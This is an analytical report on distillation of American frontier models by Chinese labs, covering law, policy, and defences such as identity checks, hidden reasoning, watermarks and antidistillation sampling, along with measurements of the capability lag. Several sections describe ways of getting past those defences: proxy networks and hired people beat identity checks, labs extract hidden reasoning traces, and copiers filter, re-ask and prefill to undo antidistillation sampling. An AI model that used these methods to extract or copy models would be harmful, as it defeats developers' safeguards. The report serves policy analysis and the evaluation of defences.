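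Such terms bind only the people who accept them by opening an account, so they don't bind a lab that buys recorded conversations from a proxy service. If an account holder breaks the terms, the leader can easily close the account. To win damages, the leader would have to show how much money it lost from the copying, which nobody has measured for any model, and then collect from a company in China. These difficulties may be one reason developers have rarely enforced the terms.

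Copyright is a poor substitute because American law protects works by human authors, so text that a model wrote by itself generally has no owner. Copyright also covers wording rather than skill, and a student model can learn to solve equations without repeating its teacher's sentences. Leading developers also defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use, so a developer that sued over training on its model's text would be challenging its own practice. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that questions about who owns the data in AI systems are fraught.

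Trade-secret law looks more promising, but it protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and a company that sells answers has disclosed them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows reverse engineering, though not misrepresentation, so a leader has a stronger case if a rival used false accounts. Reasoning traces that the leader deliberately hides are more likely to qualify as a secret than the answers it sells. In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the White House considers both this act and the main computer-fraud law inadequate against large-scale copying.

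### What governments have done

In April 2026, the Trump administration vowed to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). The White House memo's measures were mild. According to InfoCom's *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026), the government would tell AI companies about the tactics foreign actors use, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices, and consider ways to hold copiers accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was unimpressed that the government had promised only to explore penalties.

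Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further. Under his draft, the government would have to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, and consider sanctions against them. It could use emergency economic powers or the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist of firms that American companies need a licence to export to. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection by late July. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

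The bill's critics say it relies too much on breaches of terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a company could alter what counts as grounds for federal sanctions by editing its own website. According to 何, critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source work and safety research explicitly. They also object that the government could put a company on the bill's public list of attackers mainly on an AI developer's word, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. The muddled dates in the agencies' September advisory suggest that this requirement would be useful.

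In October, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a second, more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would give the standards agency NIST 180 days to define "distillation attack" with the industry's help and to write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing such attacks, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). One sponsor argues that staying ahead is very expensive for American companies and that copying rewards theft over innovation, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

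Time is short for both, because any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate in November. The provisions lawmakers were trying to attach to the year-end defence bill concerned chips, not copying.

The government can already blacklist the labs but has been reluctant to do so. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that such listings would be "on the table". Anthropic wants penalties for Alibaba in particular, because Alibaba has a New York stock listing and American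 operations to lose. Uren agrees that targeting individual companies is the more promising approach, but doubts that the administration will risk its relations with China to do it. Blacklisting a lab also wouldn't stop it from reaching a model through a proxy.

The US government has done more about chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences when Chinese companies rent large amounts of advanced computing in data centres outside the United States. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report, puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The main Olmo 3 run used 1,024 H100s, so the rule would cover a similar run. The team's later three weeks of reinforcement learning used only 224 chips, which is below the threshold. The rule should therefore hinder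 large training runs much more than modest post-training on copied text.

Chinese officials defend distillation, though no Chinese government document tells companies to copy American models specifically. But the dispute has made Chinese developers nervous. In recent months they have asked Beijing's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, according to one person quoted by Reuters in the Khaleej Times.

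### Checking who the customers are

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. To keep such customers out, developers check a user's location, phone number and payment card, and sometimes require a live biometric identity check.

Uren describes a chain of middlemen who defeat these checks for a fee, in some cases by finding real people in poor countries to pass them in person. Most of the customers are people outside AI labs, including professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. The middlemen can charge so little partly because they split subscriptions between users and sell the recorded conversations to model developers. These ordinary customers therefore pay for a system that the labs also use, and a leader would have to block a large market to keep out a few labs.

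The discount also makes copying cheaper. It would cut the illustrative cost of a dataset the size of OpenThoughts 3 from $100,000 to between $10,000 and $30,000. But buyers can't be sure which model they are getting, because some middlemen charge for a leading model and secretly pass requests to a cheaper one.

Once an account is open, a developer can look for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look suspicious. Help Net Security's summary of the advisory lists other warning signs, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying details.

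A lab that splits its requests among several providers can look like an ordinary customer to each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore began sharing information about suspected copying in spring 2026, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI want cloud platforms and API resellers to join in. Huizenga's draft bill also encouraged an information-sharing centre with government support.

Most customers have to spend some time on these checks and give up some privacy. The burden may be greater for small organisations. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine customers in these groups may find it hard to prove who they are, and they often have good reason to send a model thousands of similar questions.

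Detection has mostly ended campaigns after they had collected a large amount of output. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September report, but by then it had attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little when a single proxy network can manage more than 20,000 of them, mix copying with unrelated requests and replace each account it loses. Without detection and bans, the totals might have been far higher, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

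### Hiding the reasoning

Since releasing o1, OpenAI has shown customers only another model's summaries of its reasoning models' traces. Anthropic does the same for Claude 4, according to Libon and colleagues. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showed that it also summarises the reasoning between an agent's actions.

Replacing the full trace with a summary removes the text that helped DeepSeek's small student models most. A summary might include only the fact that one of two approaches was rejected, whereas the full trace contains every step of both, including the mistake and the steps that exposed it.

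Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers. A programmer can't read why an agent made a strange decision, and researchers who study how models reason have less to work with. But customers still get the same final answer, so hiding the reasoning hurts them much less than making the model worse would.

Labs have responded by asking models to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, or by trying to extract the hidden traces themselves. Anthropic now has detectors for such requests. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, and it may leave out the false starts that help a student model learn to check its work. The labs' efforts suggest that they lose something valuable when traces are hidden, but no published experiment compares students trained on a leading model's full traces with those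 trained on its summaries.

Hiding reasoning traces protects agents less well. An agent that works on a customer's computer has to send that computer the commands to run and the changes to make to files. The developer can hide the reasoning behind each action but not the action itself, so a follower can train on the record of what the agent did.

Besides restricting token probabilities, AI developers have removed features that could help copiers. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of the model's answer. Honest customers had used that feature to control the format of answers.

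### Marking text so that copying shows later

A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that readers don't notice but the developer can detect. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and others (2023), the previous token and a secret key divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and the rest before each new token. The model then gives green tokens slightly higher scores. If green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and a text of $n$ tokens contains $g$ of them, the developer computes

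$$z = \frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 green tokens. A text with 560 has $z \approx 3.8$, and a score at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 13,000 unmarked texts.

A student trained on enough marked text may pick up a weaker version of the same preference. Suppose it chooses green tokens 52% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, that gives a $z$ of 1.3, which is too low to rule out chance, but over 10,000 tokens it gives 4.0. The leader can easily collect that much text once the follower's model is on sale or open to download.

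The mark affects customers little, because it makes the model only slightly more likely to choose some words. But it is hardest to apply in mathematics and code, the subjects copiers want most, because often only one token is correct. Rewriting the text also weakens the mark. Finding the mark would not show how the follower got the text, which it might have bought or collected from the web by accident. Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude is a similar but accidental mark, and its origin is just as uncertain.

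A watermark helps a leader only after the follower has trained a model on its outputs, and only if a court or government is willing to act on the evidence. Given the gaps in the law, the main use of watermarks may be to support sanctions with better evidence than the accusers have published so far.

### Making the text worse to learn from

Other defences try to spoil the text as training material while keeping it useful to readers. One, found in the leaked Claude Code source, secretly adds descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, so anyone who trains a student model on recorded sessions may teach it about tools that don't exist.

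*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) does this for each word. The developer keeps a small proxy model as a stand-in for the copier's student, whose details it doesn't know. Before the teacher writes its next token, the method estimates how much each candidate token would harm the proxy if the proxy trained on it. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's parameters, $\ell$ its loss on a set of test problems, and $Q_\theta(v \mid x)$ the probability it gives to token $v$ after the text $x$. A small training step on $v$ changes that loss roughly in proportion to

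$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta)\cdot \nabla_\theta \ln Q_\theta(v \mid x)$$

The teacher, whose own probabilities are $P$, then picks its token with probability

$$\Pr(v) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\ln P(v \mid x)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary sampling. As $\lambda$ rises, the teacher chooses harmful tokens more often. Suppose that $T$ is 1 and that the teacher gives two ways of continuing a solution probabilities of 70% and 30%. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 1.5 for the second and zero for the first, the second becomes the more likely choice, at 66%.

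Computing $\Delta$ exactly for every word in the vocabulary would be too slow. The method instead moves the proxy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse, and checks which tokens the damaged proxy likes more than the original does:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\ln Q_{\theta+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)}(v \mid x) - \ln Q_\theta(v \mid x)}{\epsilon}$$

This defense also makes the teacher model less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Libon and colleagues found that a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. Simply raising the temperature gave a much worse tradeoff. Even so, few customers would pay for a leading model that had become 20% less accurate, and the loss affects everyone who uses the model, including those who aren't copying it.

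### How to test such a defence

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim like this means little without a description of what the copier can do. They describe a copier by its query budget $Q$ (the number of requests it can make), its data budget $D$ (the number of different questions it has), and everything the API lets it send and see. Most published tests of such defences assume a copier that asks each question once and trains on the answers unchanged.

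Researchers repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same small models and the same 5,231 questions, but before training the student, they deleted the repetitive passages that often appeared in the altered answers. This step requires no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence, and it raised the student's accuracy well above the figure in the original test. Training on the most heavily altered text, which had made students less accurate in the original test, now made them more accurate.

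Next, they let the copier ask again when an answer was wrong. When the copier could make twice as many requests as there were questions, the three weakest settings of the defence lost almost all their effect. When they also let the copier supply the first word of each answer, the student's accuracy recovered almost fully at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate, if the copier could make enough requests. The same defence could cut a student's accuracy by 40% or by a few percent, depending on how many requests the copier could make.

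A developer can't solve this by allowing fewer requests. Honest customers also ask again when they get a wrong answer, so a limit low enough to stop the copier would stop them too. A customer needs about 1.4 attempts on average for a question the model gets right 70% of the time, and more for harder questions. When the researchers gave the copier only as many requests as an honest customer would need, the stronger settings of the defence failed almost completely. Those settings had made the model less accurate, so honest customers needed more requests and the copier's allowance rose with theirs.

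These experiments tested one defence on small models doing school arithmetic, where anyone with the answer key can tell which answers are wrong. A copier would find errors harder to spot in long agent tasks. But Allouah and colleagues, whom Libon and colleagues cite, also found that several such defences were much less effective against a student that gave more weight to the most useful traces. In neighbouring fields, stronger attacks later broke jailbreak defences and tools meant to protect artists' work from image generators.

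### Altering answers for suspects only

A developer can change its answers only for suspected copiers, leaving most customers unaffected. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this as one of three immediate steps. According to Help Net Security, developers can vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes, or make the style inconsistent. They can also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies also mention adding random noise to outputs, a method called differential privacy, but acknowledge that this can make a model less accurate and useful.

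Moving suspected copiers to a weaker model is the simplest of these measures and may be the most effective, since they pay full price for a worse teacher. Making some answers wrong may not work. In the OpenThoughts experiments, student models learned about as well when the teacher's wrong answers were left in, and a wrong answer can harm an honest customer more than it harms a copier.

The advisory says that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. A developer therefore has to make its changes too subtle for the copier to notice but large enough to harm the student model.

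The danger is that a developer will suspect the wrong people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a million accounts, that copiers run 1,000 of them, and that its detector catches 900 of those:

| Share of honest accounts wrongly flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,990 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% |

Because copiers are rare, even a detector that clears 99.9% of honest customers would flag more honest accounts than copiers.

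If the developer asks for identification, a wrongly flagged customer loses an hour. If it secretly gives worse answers instead, the customer may put poor code into a product without ever learning why it is poor, and can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Companies that run automated systems day and night are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because their usage matches the warning signs.

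Researchers who measure what models can do could also be mistaken for copiers, since they too send questions in bulk and score the answers. If a developer secretly moved a safety tester to a weaker model, the tester could publish a false reassurance about the stronger one. The agencies say that developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when models change, which helps only if the developer knows who they are. The advice also distinguishes suspected copiers from confirmed ones, but developers can secretly alter answers in both cases. Restricting secret changes to confirmed cases would protect customers better, but it would leave copiers alone for longer.

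### Signs that followers have slowed

In late November 2026, Reuters reported that defences against distillation had begun to delay Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not. One person told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. Another said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot by making it much harder to collect training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

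This is the best evidence so far that the defences have any effect, but it is weak. Each claim comes from one unnamed person, and neither includes the length of the delay the safeguards caused. A lab that is late has reason to blame outsiders, and chip restrictions, which were tightening at the same time, could also have contributed to the delay. The report does not separate the effect of account bans from that of hidden traces or altered answers. The evidence also seems to conflict with the October report that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, although both could be true if the labs collected that data before OpenAI's defences improved.

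If the safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai still depends on copied text to some extent. But people who think copying matters little would also expect a temporary delay.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot has responded by starting to distil from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases have become attractive sources. A follower that can't reach the best model can copy the next best. If that model is two months behind the leader's, the switch adds about two months to the follower's lag. A leader therefore gains little from strong defences unless its nearest rivals have them too.

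### Keeping the model back

A follower can't copy answers it never sees. In June 2026, US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly made both models unavailable. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls. Uren thinks they would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

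How much a developer loses by holding a model back depends on its rivals. At the recent pace of one frontier release every 51 days, a model held back for six months reaches the market after about three newer releases, and many customers will have gone elsewhere. If all the leading developers waited equally long, none would lose customers to the others, but each would have a reason to start selling before the rest. The developer also pays for training months before the model brings in any revenue.

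As a compromise, a developer can sell only to a few approved customers. It keeps some of the revenue and has far fewer accounts to watch, and a proxy service can't get access by opening accounts in bulk. But this leaves everyone else without access, including the small companies and researchers who already have the most trouble with identity checks. The protection also ends when the developer releases the model more widely.

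### What followers can use instead

Even if a leader kept its newest model from every Chinese lab, the labs could still learn from text the leader had already sold. Conversation logs are probably the best source of this text, because buying them requires no account with the leader and a new model's answers appear in them as soon as the middlemen's customers start using the model. Uren expected Fable's answers to appear in these logs once the controls ended.

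The open web also contains a lot of AI-written text, which a follower can collect for almost nothing. This text is older and more mixed than a set of logs, and it seldom includes the full record of an agent's work. A leader can't withdraw it, and a follower may train on it without meaning to.

Open-weight models are the easiest teachers to use, because a follower can run them without limit and apply the efficient on-policy methods that can't be used with a closed model. OpenThoughts 3 got its results without using any leading American model.

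But the best open-weight models come largely from the followers, and they trail the leaders by about four months. Training on these models can spread abilities that some follower already has, which helps the weaker labs more than the strongest. If the models are good partly because they were trained on the leaders' answers, closing off those answers would in time make the open-weight models worse to learn from as well.

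## What the measured gaps say about copying

The three views lead to different predictions about the lag, so measuring it should help decide between them. Followers are about half a year behind on most broad measures, but there is much less evidence about why.

### What each view predicts

If copying determines the lag, the lag starts when the leader releases a model, because rivals can't copy the model before then. It should be shortest for abilities whose outputs are easy to collect, and it should grow when the leader cuts off access or hides its model's reasoning traces.

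If computing power determines the lag, it should grow and shrink with the gap in computing power. The lag should start on the day the leader's model reaches an ability, whether or not the leader sells the model. Changes to the API shouldn't matter much.

If followers' own training determines how far they lag, losing access to a rival's outputs should delay them temporarily but change the lag little in the long run. The lag should also be shortest where results are easy to check, because reinforcement learning works best there. But mathematics and programming are easy to check and to copy, so a short lag in those fields fits equally well with the view that copying determines the lag.

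### How far behind the followers are

The most widely used figures come from Epoch AI. For each day in a period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The test favors open-weight models, because Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts an open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

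Others use the Artificial Analysis index, which weights coding and agent tasks heavily. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between each open-weight model and the first proprietary model that scored at least as high. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* compares Kimi K3 with the American models just above and below it on both that index and the ECI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports an estimate by the US government's testing centre, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists recent results for individual fields.

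| What was compared | Date | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek's newest model, US government tests | April 2026 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
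| Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks is similar, at four to seven months.

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Kimi K3 is about six weeks behind on one index and about five months behind on the other, because it is much better at coding and agent work than at subjects such as research mathematics.

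The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI says its four-month lag would become six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. The average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) supports the longer figure, since 8 points take about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's more generous rule is probably why the simple lag model fitted the four months but not the 8 points.

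Even seven months may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't use to prepare their models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from hosting companies running open-weight models badly, but the testers discussed in the paper choose their hosts carefully.

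### The gap in points since 2023

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models is a fair measure of the American lead. These snapshots combine several editions of the index, whose scores differ by a point or two. The last row uses SCSP's figures.

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
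| End of September 2023 | GPT-4, 126 | Qwen-14B, 112 | 14 |
| January 2025 | o1, 143 | DeepSeek-R1, 139 | 3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154 | Qwen3-Max, 145 | 9 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159 | Kimi K2.6, 152 | 8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 |

The gap was even wider before Alibaba released Qwen-14B in late September 2023. It had shrunk a lot by January 2025, and since then it has gone up and down without a clear trend.

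The gap on any single date depends heavily on who has just released a model. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145 and xAI's new Grok 4 scored 147. By November, the best Chinese score had barely moved, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. The gap widened in those four months because American labs had a run of strong releases and Chinese labs didn't, so the change is little evidence about copying.

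### Is catching up getting faster?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each era. They find that this time halved with each era.

In the early era, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

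Three eras give only two comparisons, and the second depends on which model is the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If we count from GPT-5.2, the time fell by about 30% rather than by half.

The shorter times may also reflect smaller initial gaps. Llama 2, the first serious open-weight contender, started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models took a year to close that gap. R1 started 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed that gap in four months. Both gaps closed at about 3 points a month, although scores from different eras aren't on the same scale.

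Followers may be matching the first model of each era sooner while staying about as far behind the current leader, because the leaders are moving faster too. On Epoch AI's measure, the lag behind the current leader rose slightly, from three months to four.

### Does the gap follow computing power?

Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in computing hasn't changed much, and that this is why the gap in ability hasn't either. It admits that it lacks good data on total computing budgets. It does have estimates for the training of individual models, which allow a rough check:

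| American model | Chinese model | Ratio of training compute | ECI gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Qwen-14B | 84 | 14 |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | 14 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | Qwen3-235B | 104 | 2 |

In the first three pairs, the gap in ability rises with the gap in training compute, which looks like good evidence for the computing view. Grok 4 doesn't fit this pattern, because it used about a hundred times as much compute as its Chinese rival but scored only 2 points higher. Epoch AI thinks xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size, and it calls its compute estimates for o1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

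The gap shrank between 2023 and 2025. This fits the computing view, because Chinese labs began training much larger models in those years. But it also fits the other views, because those labs gained experience and had better models to copy.

### Do developers improve most where their rivals are strong?

Copying should be visible in individual abilities. If a rival's model gets much better at mathematics, its answers become better training data for mathematics, so a follower's next model should improve at mathematics in particular.

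*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The data run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. The paper examines 106 occasions, across 12 developers, when a new model replaced the developer's previous best.

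Developers improved most where they had been furthest behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by 10 more points in one category than in another, its next model gained about 4.8 more points in the first category (standard error 1.17). Random errors in the ratings would produce some of this effect, because when a model scores too low by chance, its gap looks larger and the next model appears to improve more. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate hardly changed.

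A gap can be large because the developer is weak or because the rival is strong, and only a strong rival offers more to copy. In an appendix, they therefore estimated the two effects separately:

$$\text{new score} = 0.363 \times \text{old score} - 0.078 \times \text{rival's score} + \cdots$$

The dots stand for each developer's usual level in each category, changes shared by everyone in a quarter, and random error. Subtracting the old score from both sides gives the improvement:

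$$\text{improvement} = -0.637 \times \text{old score} - 0.078 \times \text{rival's score} + \cdots$$

Nearly all of the effect comes from the developer's own weakness. If the gap drove improvement, the two coefficients would be equal in size and the rival's would be positive. The rival's coefficient has a standard error of 0.116, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.15. A rival that is 10 points stronger in a category is associated with at most about 1.5 extra points in the developer's next model, and quite possibly with none.

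This counts against copying as the main reason developers catch up, but the test has several weaknesses. It uses the rival's score from just before the developer's new model came out, which is too late for the new model to have learned from the rival's. A score from four or six months earlier would be fairer. If everyone copied the leader equally in all categories, the statistical model would count the resulting improvement as an effect of the quarter rather than of copying. The 12 developers also include the leaders, who have little reason to copy anyone, which would dilute an effect that is strong among followers.

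Raman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data why developers catch up. They suggest diminishing returns, meaning that improving a weak area takes fewer resources than improving a strong one, which would be true with or without copying.

The other results also do not establish the cause. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. The catch-up estimate was 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for those in 2026. Anthropic's counts of copying rose steeply in 2026, but developers were also scaling up reinforcement learning at the time.

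A student model might also inherit its teacher's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues found no pattern common to all developers, though some groups of developers have similar ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, for example, are both relatively strong at following instructions. Comparing Claude's pattern with those of models from the labs accused of copying it would be more informative, and the same data should make that possible.

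### When leaders restricted access

Sudden changes in followers' access to a leader's outputs are the best available substitute for an experiment. If copying determines how far behind followers are, they should fall further behind after losing access.

The longest-running case is the hiding of reasoning traces, which began with o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and the American lead shrank to about 3 points. If followers had needed those traces, reasoning should have spread slowly.

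GPT-4, by comparison, had no hidden reasoning, so anyone could collect everything it wrote. Yet *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match it on a test called WeirdML. Followers were therefore slower to match GPT-4, even though it was easier to copy.

This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that access to traces didn't determine how quickly followers caught up in those years. Followers had less computing power and experience in 2023, and OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of having obtained hidden traces. R1 also matched o1-preview on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks only after its May 2025 update.

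Regional bans are less useful as evidence. Anthropic's ban didn't keep Alibaba out, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if labs lost access. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 cut everyone off, but it was too short to affect the measured lag much.

Withheld models offer a cleaner test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, selected partners got it on April 7, and the public got a similar model, Fable 5, on June 9. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161. Suppose that followers are always six months behind:

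| When the clock starts | When a follower should reach 161 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's staff have the model (February 24) | Late August 2026 |
| Selected partners get it (April 7) | Early October 2026 |
| The public gets Fable 5 (June 9) | Early December 2026 |

The copying view predicts the last date, and the other two views allow the earlier ones. SCSP's score of 158 for Kimi K3 in July suggests that Chinese labs had not yet reached that level. Extending the overall Chinese trend gives March 2027, later than any of these dates, while extending Moonshot's faster trend gives late December 2026.

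Even so, the test probably can't settle the matter, because the 90% interval for Mythos Preview's score runs from 158 to 166. That range equals about seven months of progress, while the starting dates differ by only three and a half months.

Withholding models also distorts the measured lag. The ECI usually dates a model from its release and leaves out models without enough public benchmark results, so it can't show whether followers were already close behind an unreleased model. Epoch AI warns that missing models may make the leaders' advantage look smaller than it is.

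The new safeguards of autumn 2026 have already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, according to Reuters' sources, so they may provide a larger test. But if the lag grows in 2027, people will disagree about the reason, because the American rule on renting computing abroad took effect that same autumn. The labs may have lost access to chips and to copied text at about the same time.

### Why a steady lag fits every view

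The copying view predicts a steady lag if collecting a new model's outputs and training on them always takes about the same time. The own-training view also predicts one if followers always need several months to build tasks and checkers for an ability the leader has shown to be possible.

The computing view also predicts a steady lag as long as the gap in computing stays the same. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of $G$ each year, and the follower has $k$ times less than the leader. The follower reaches the leader's level once the requirement has fallen by a factor of $k$, so the lag in years is

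$$L = \frac{\ln k}{\ln G}$$

The MIRI team estimated that the computing requirement falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would lag by seven to ten months, which is close to the measured lag. The formula leaves out growth in the follower's computing power, which would shorten the lag.

But the MIRI estimate includes whatever copying contributes. If, to use invented numbers, the computing requirement falls 60-fold a year with copying and 30-fold without it, stopping copying would lengthen the lag from about 6.7 months to 8.1. Copying would then double the yearly reduction but shorten the lag by only about six weeks. It could therefore save followers a lot of computing without having much effect on how far behind they are.

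### What would separate the views

The most useful data would be the dates when each lab lost access. Anthropic knows when it banned each lab's accounts, and with those dates outside researchers could compare the next models from labs that had just lost access with those from labs that hadn't. They would need several labs because the scores are noisy. Kimi K2.6's score of 152 has an interval from 148 to 159, so a two-month delay, which would lower a score by a little over 2 points, would be too small to detect from one model.

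Comparing how far followers lag in hacking and in ordinary programming could help separate the effects of copying from those of their own training. Followers can use reinforcement learning to train hacking skills, because a lab can often check automatically whether an attack on a test system worked. But leading developers restrict what their models will do in this field, which leaves less to copy. A longer lag in hacking than in ordinary programming would therefore suggest that access to the leader's outputs matters. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks looks longer than its overall estimate of four months, but not longer than the six months it gets with the stricter rule. Researchers would have to measure the lag in both fields by the same method, preferably on private tests.

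To test the computing view, researchers would need followers' total computing budgets over several years, including rented and smuggled chips. Leaders could help by publishing the dates when they finished training their models. Researchers could then tell whether followers' progress starts from the end of training or from the public release.

The most direct evidence would still come from comparing two versions of the same large model, one trained with a rival's outputs and one without. The accused labs have little reason to publish such a result, but a leading lab could run a similar experiment by training one of its weaker models on text from its best one. We would learn more about copying from the full results of Anthropic's own distillation research than from another year of lag measurements.
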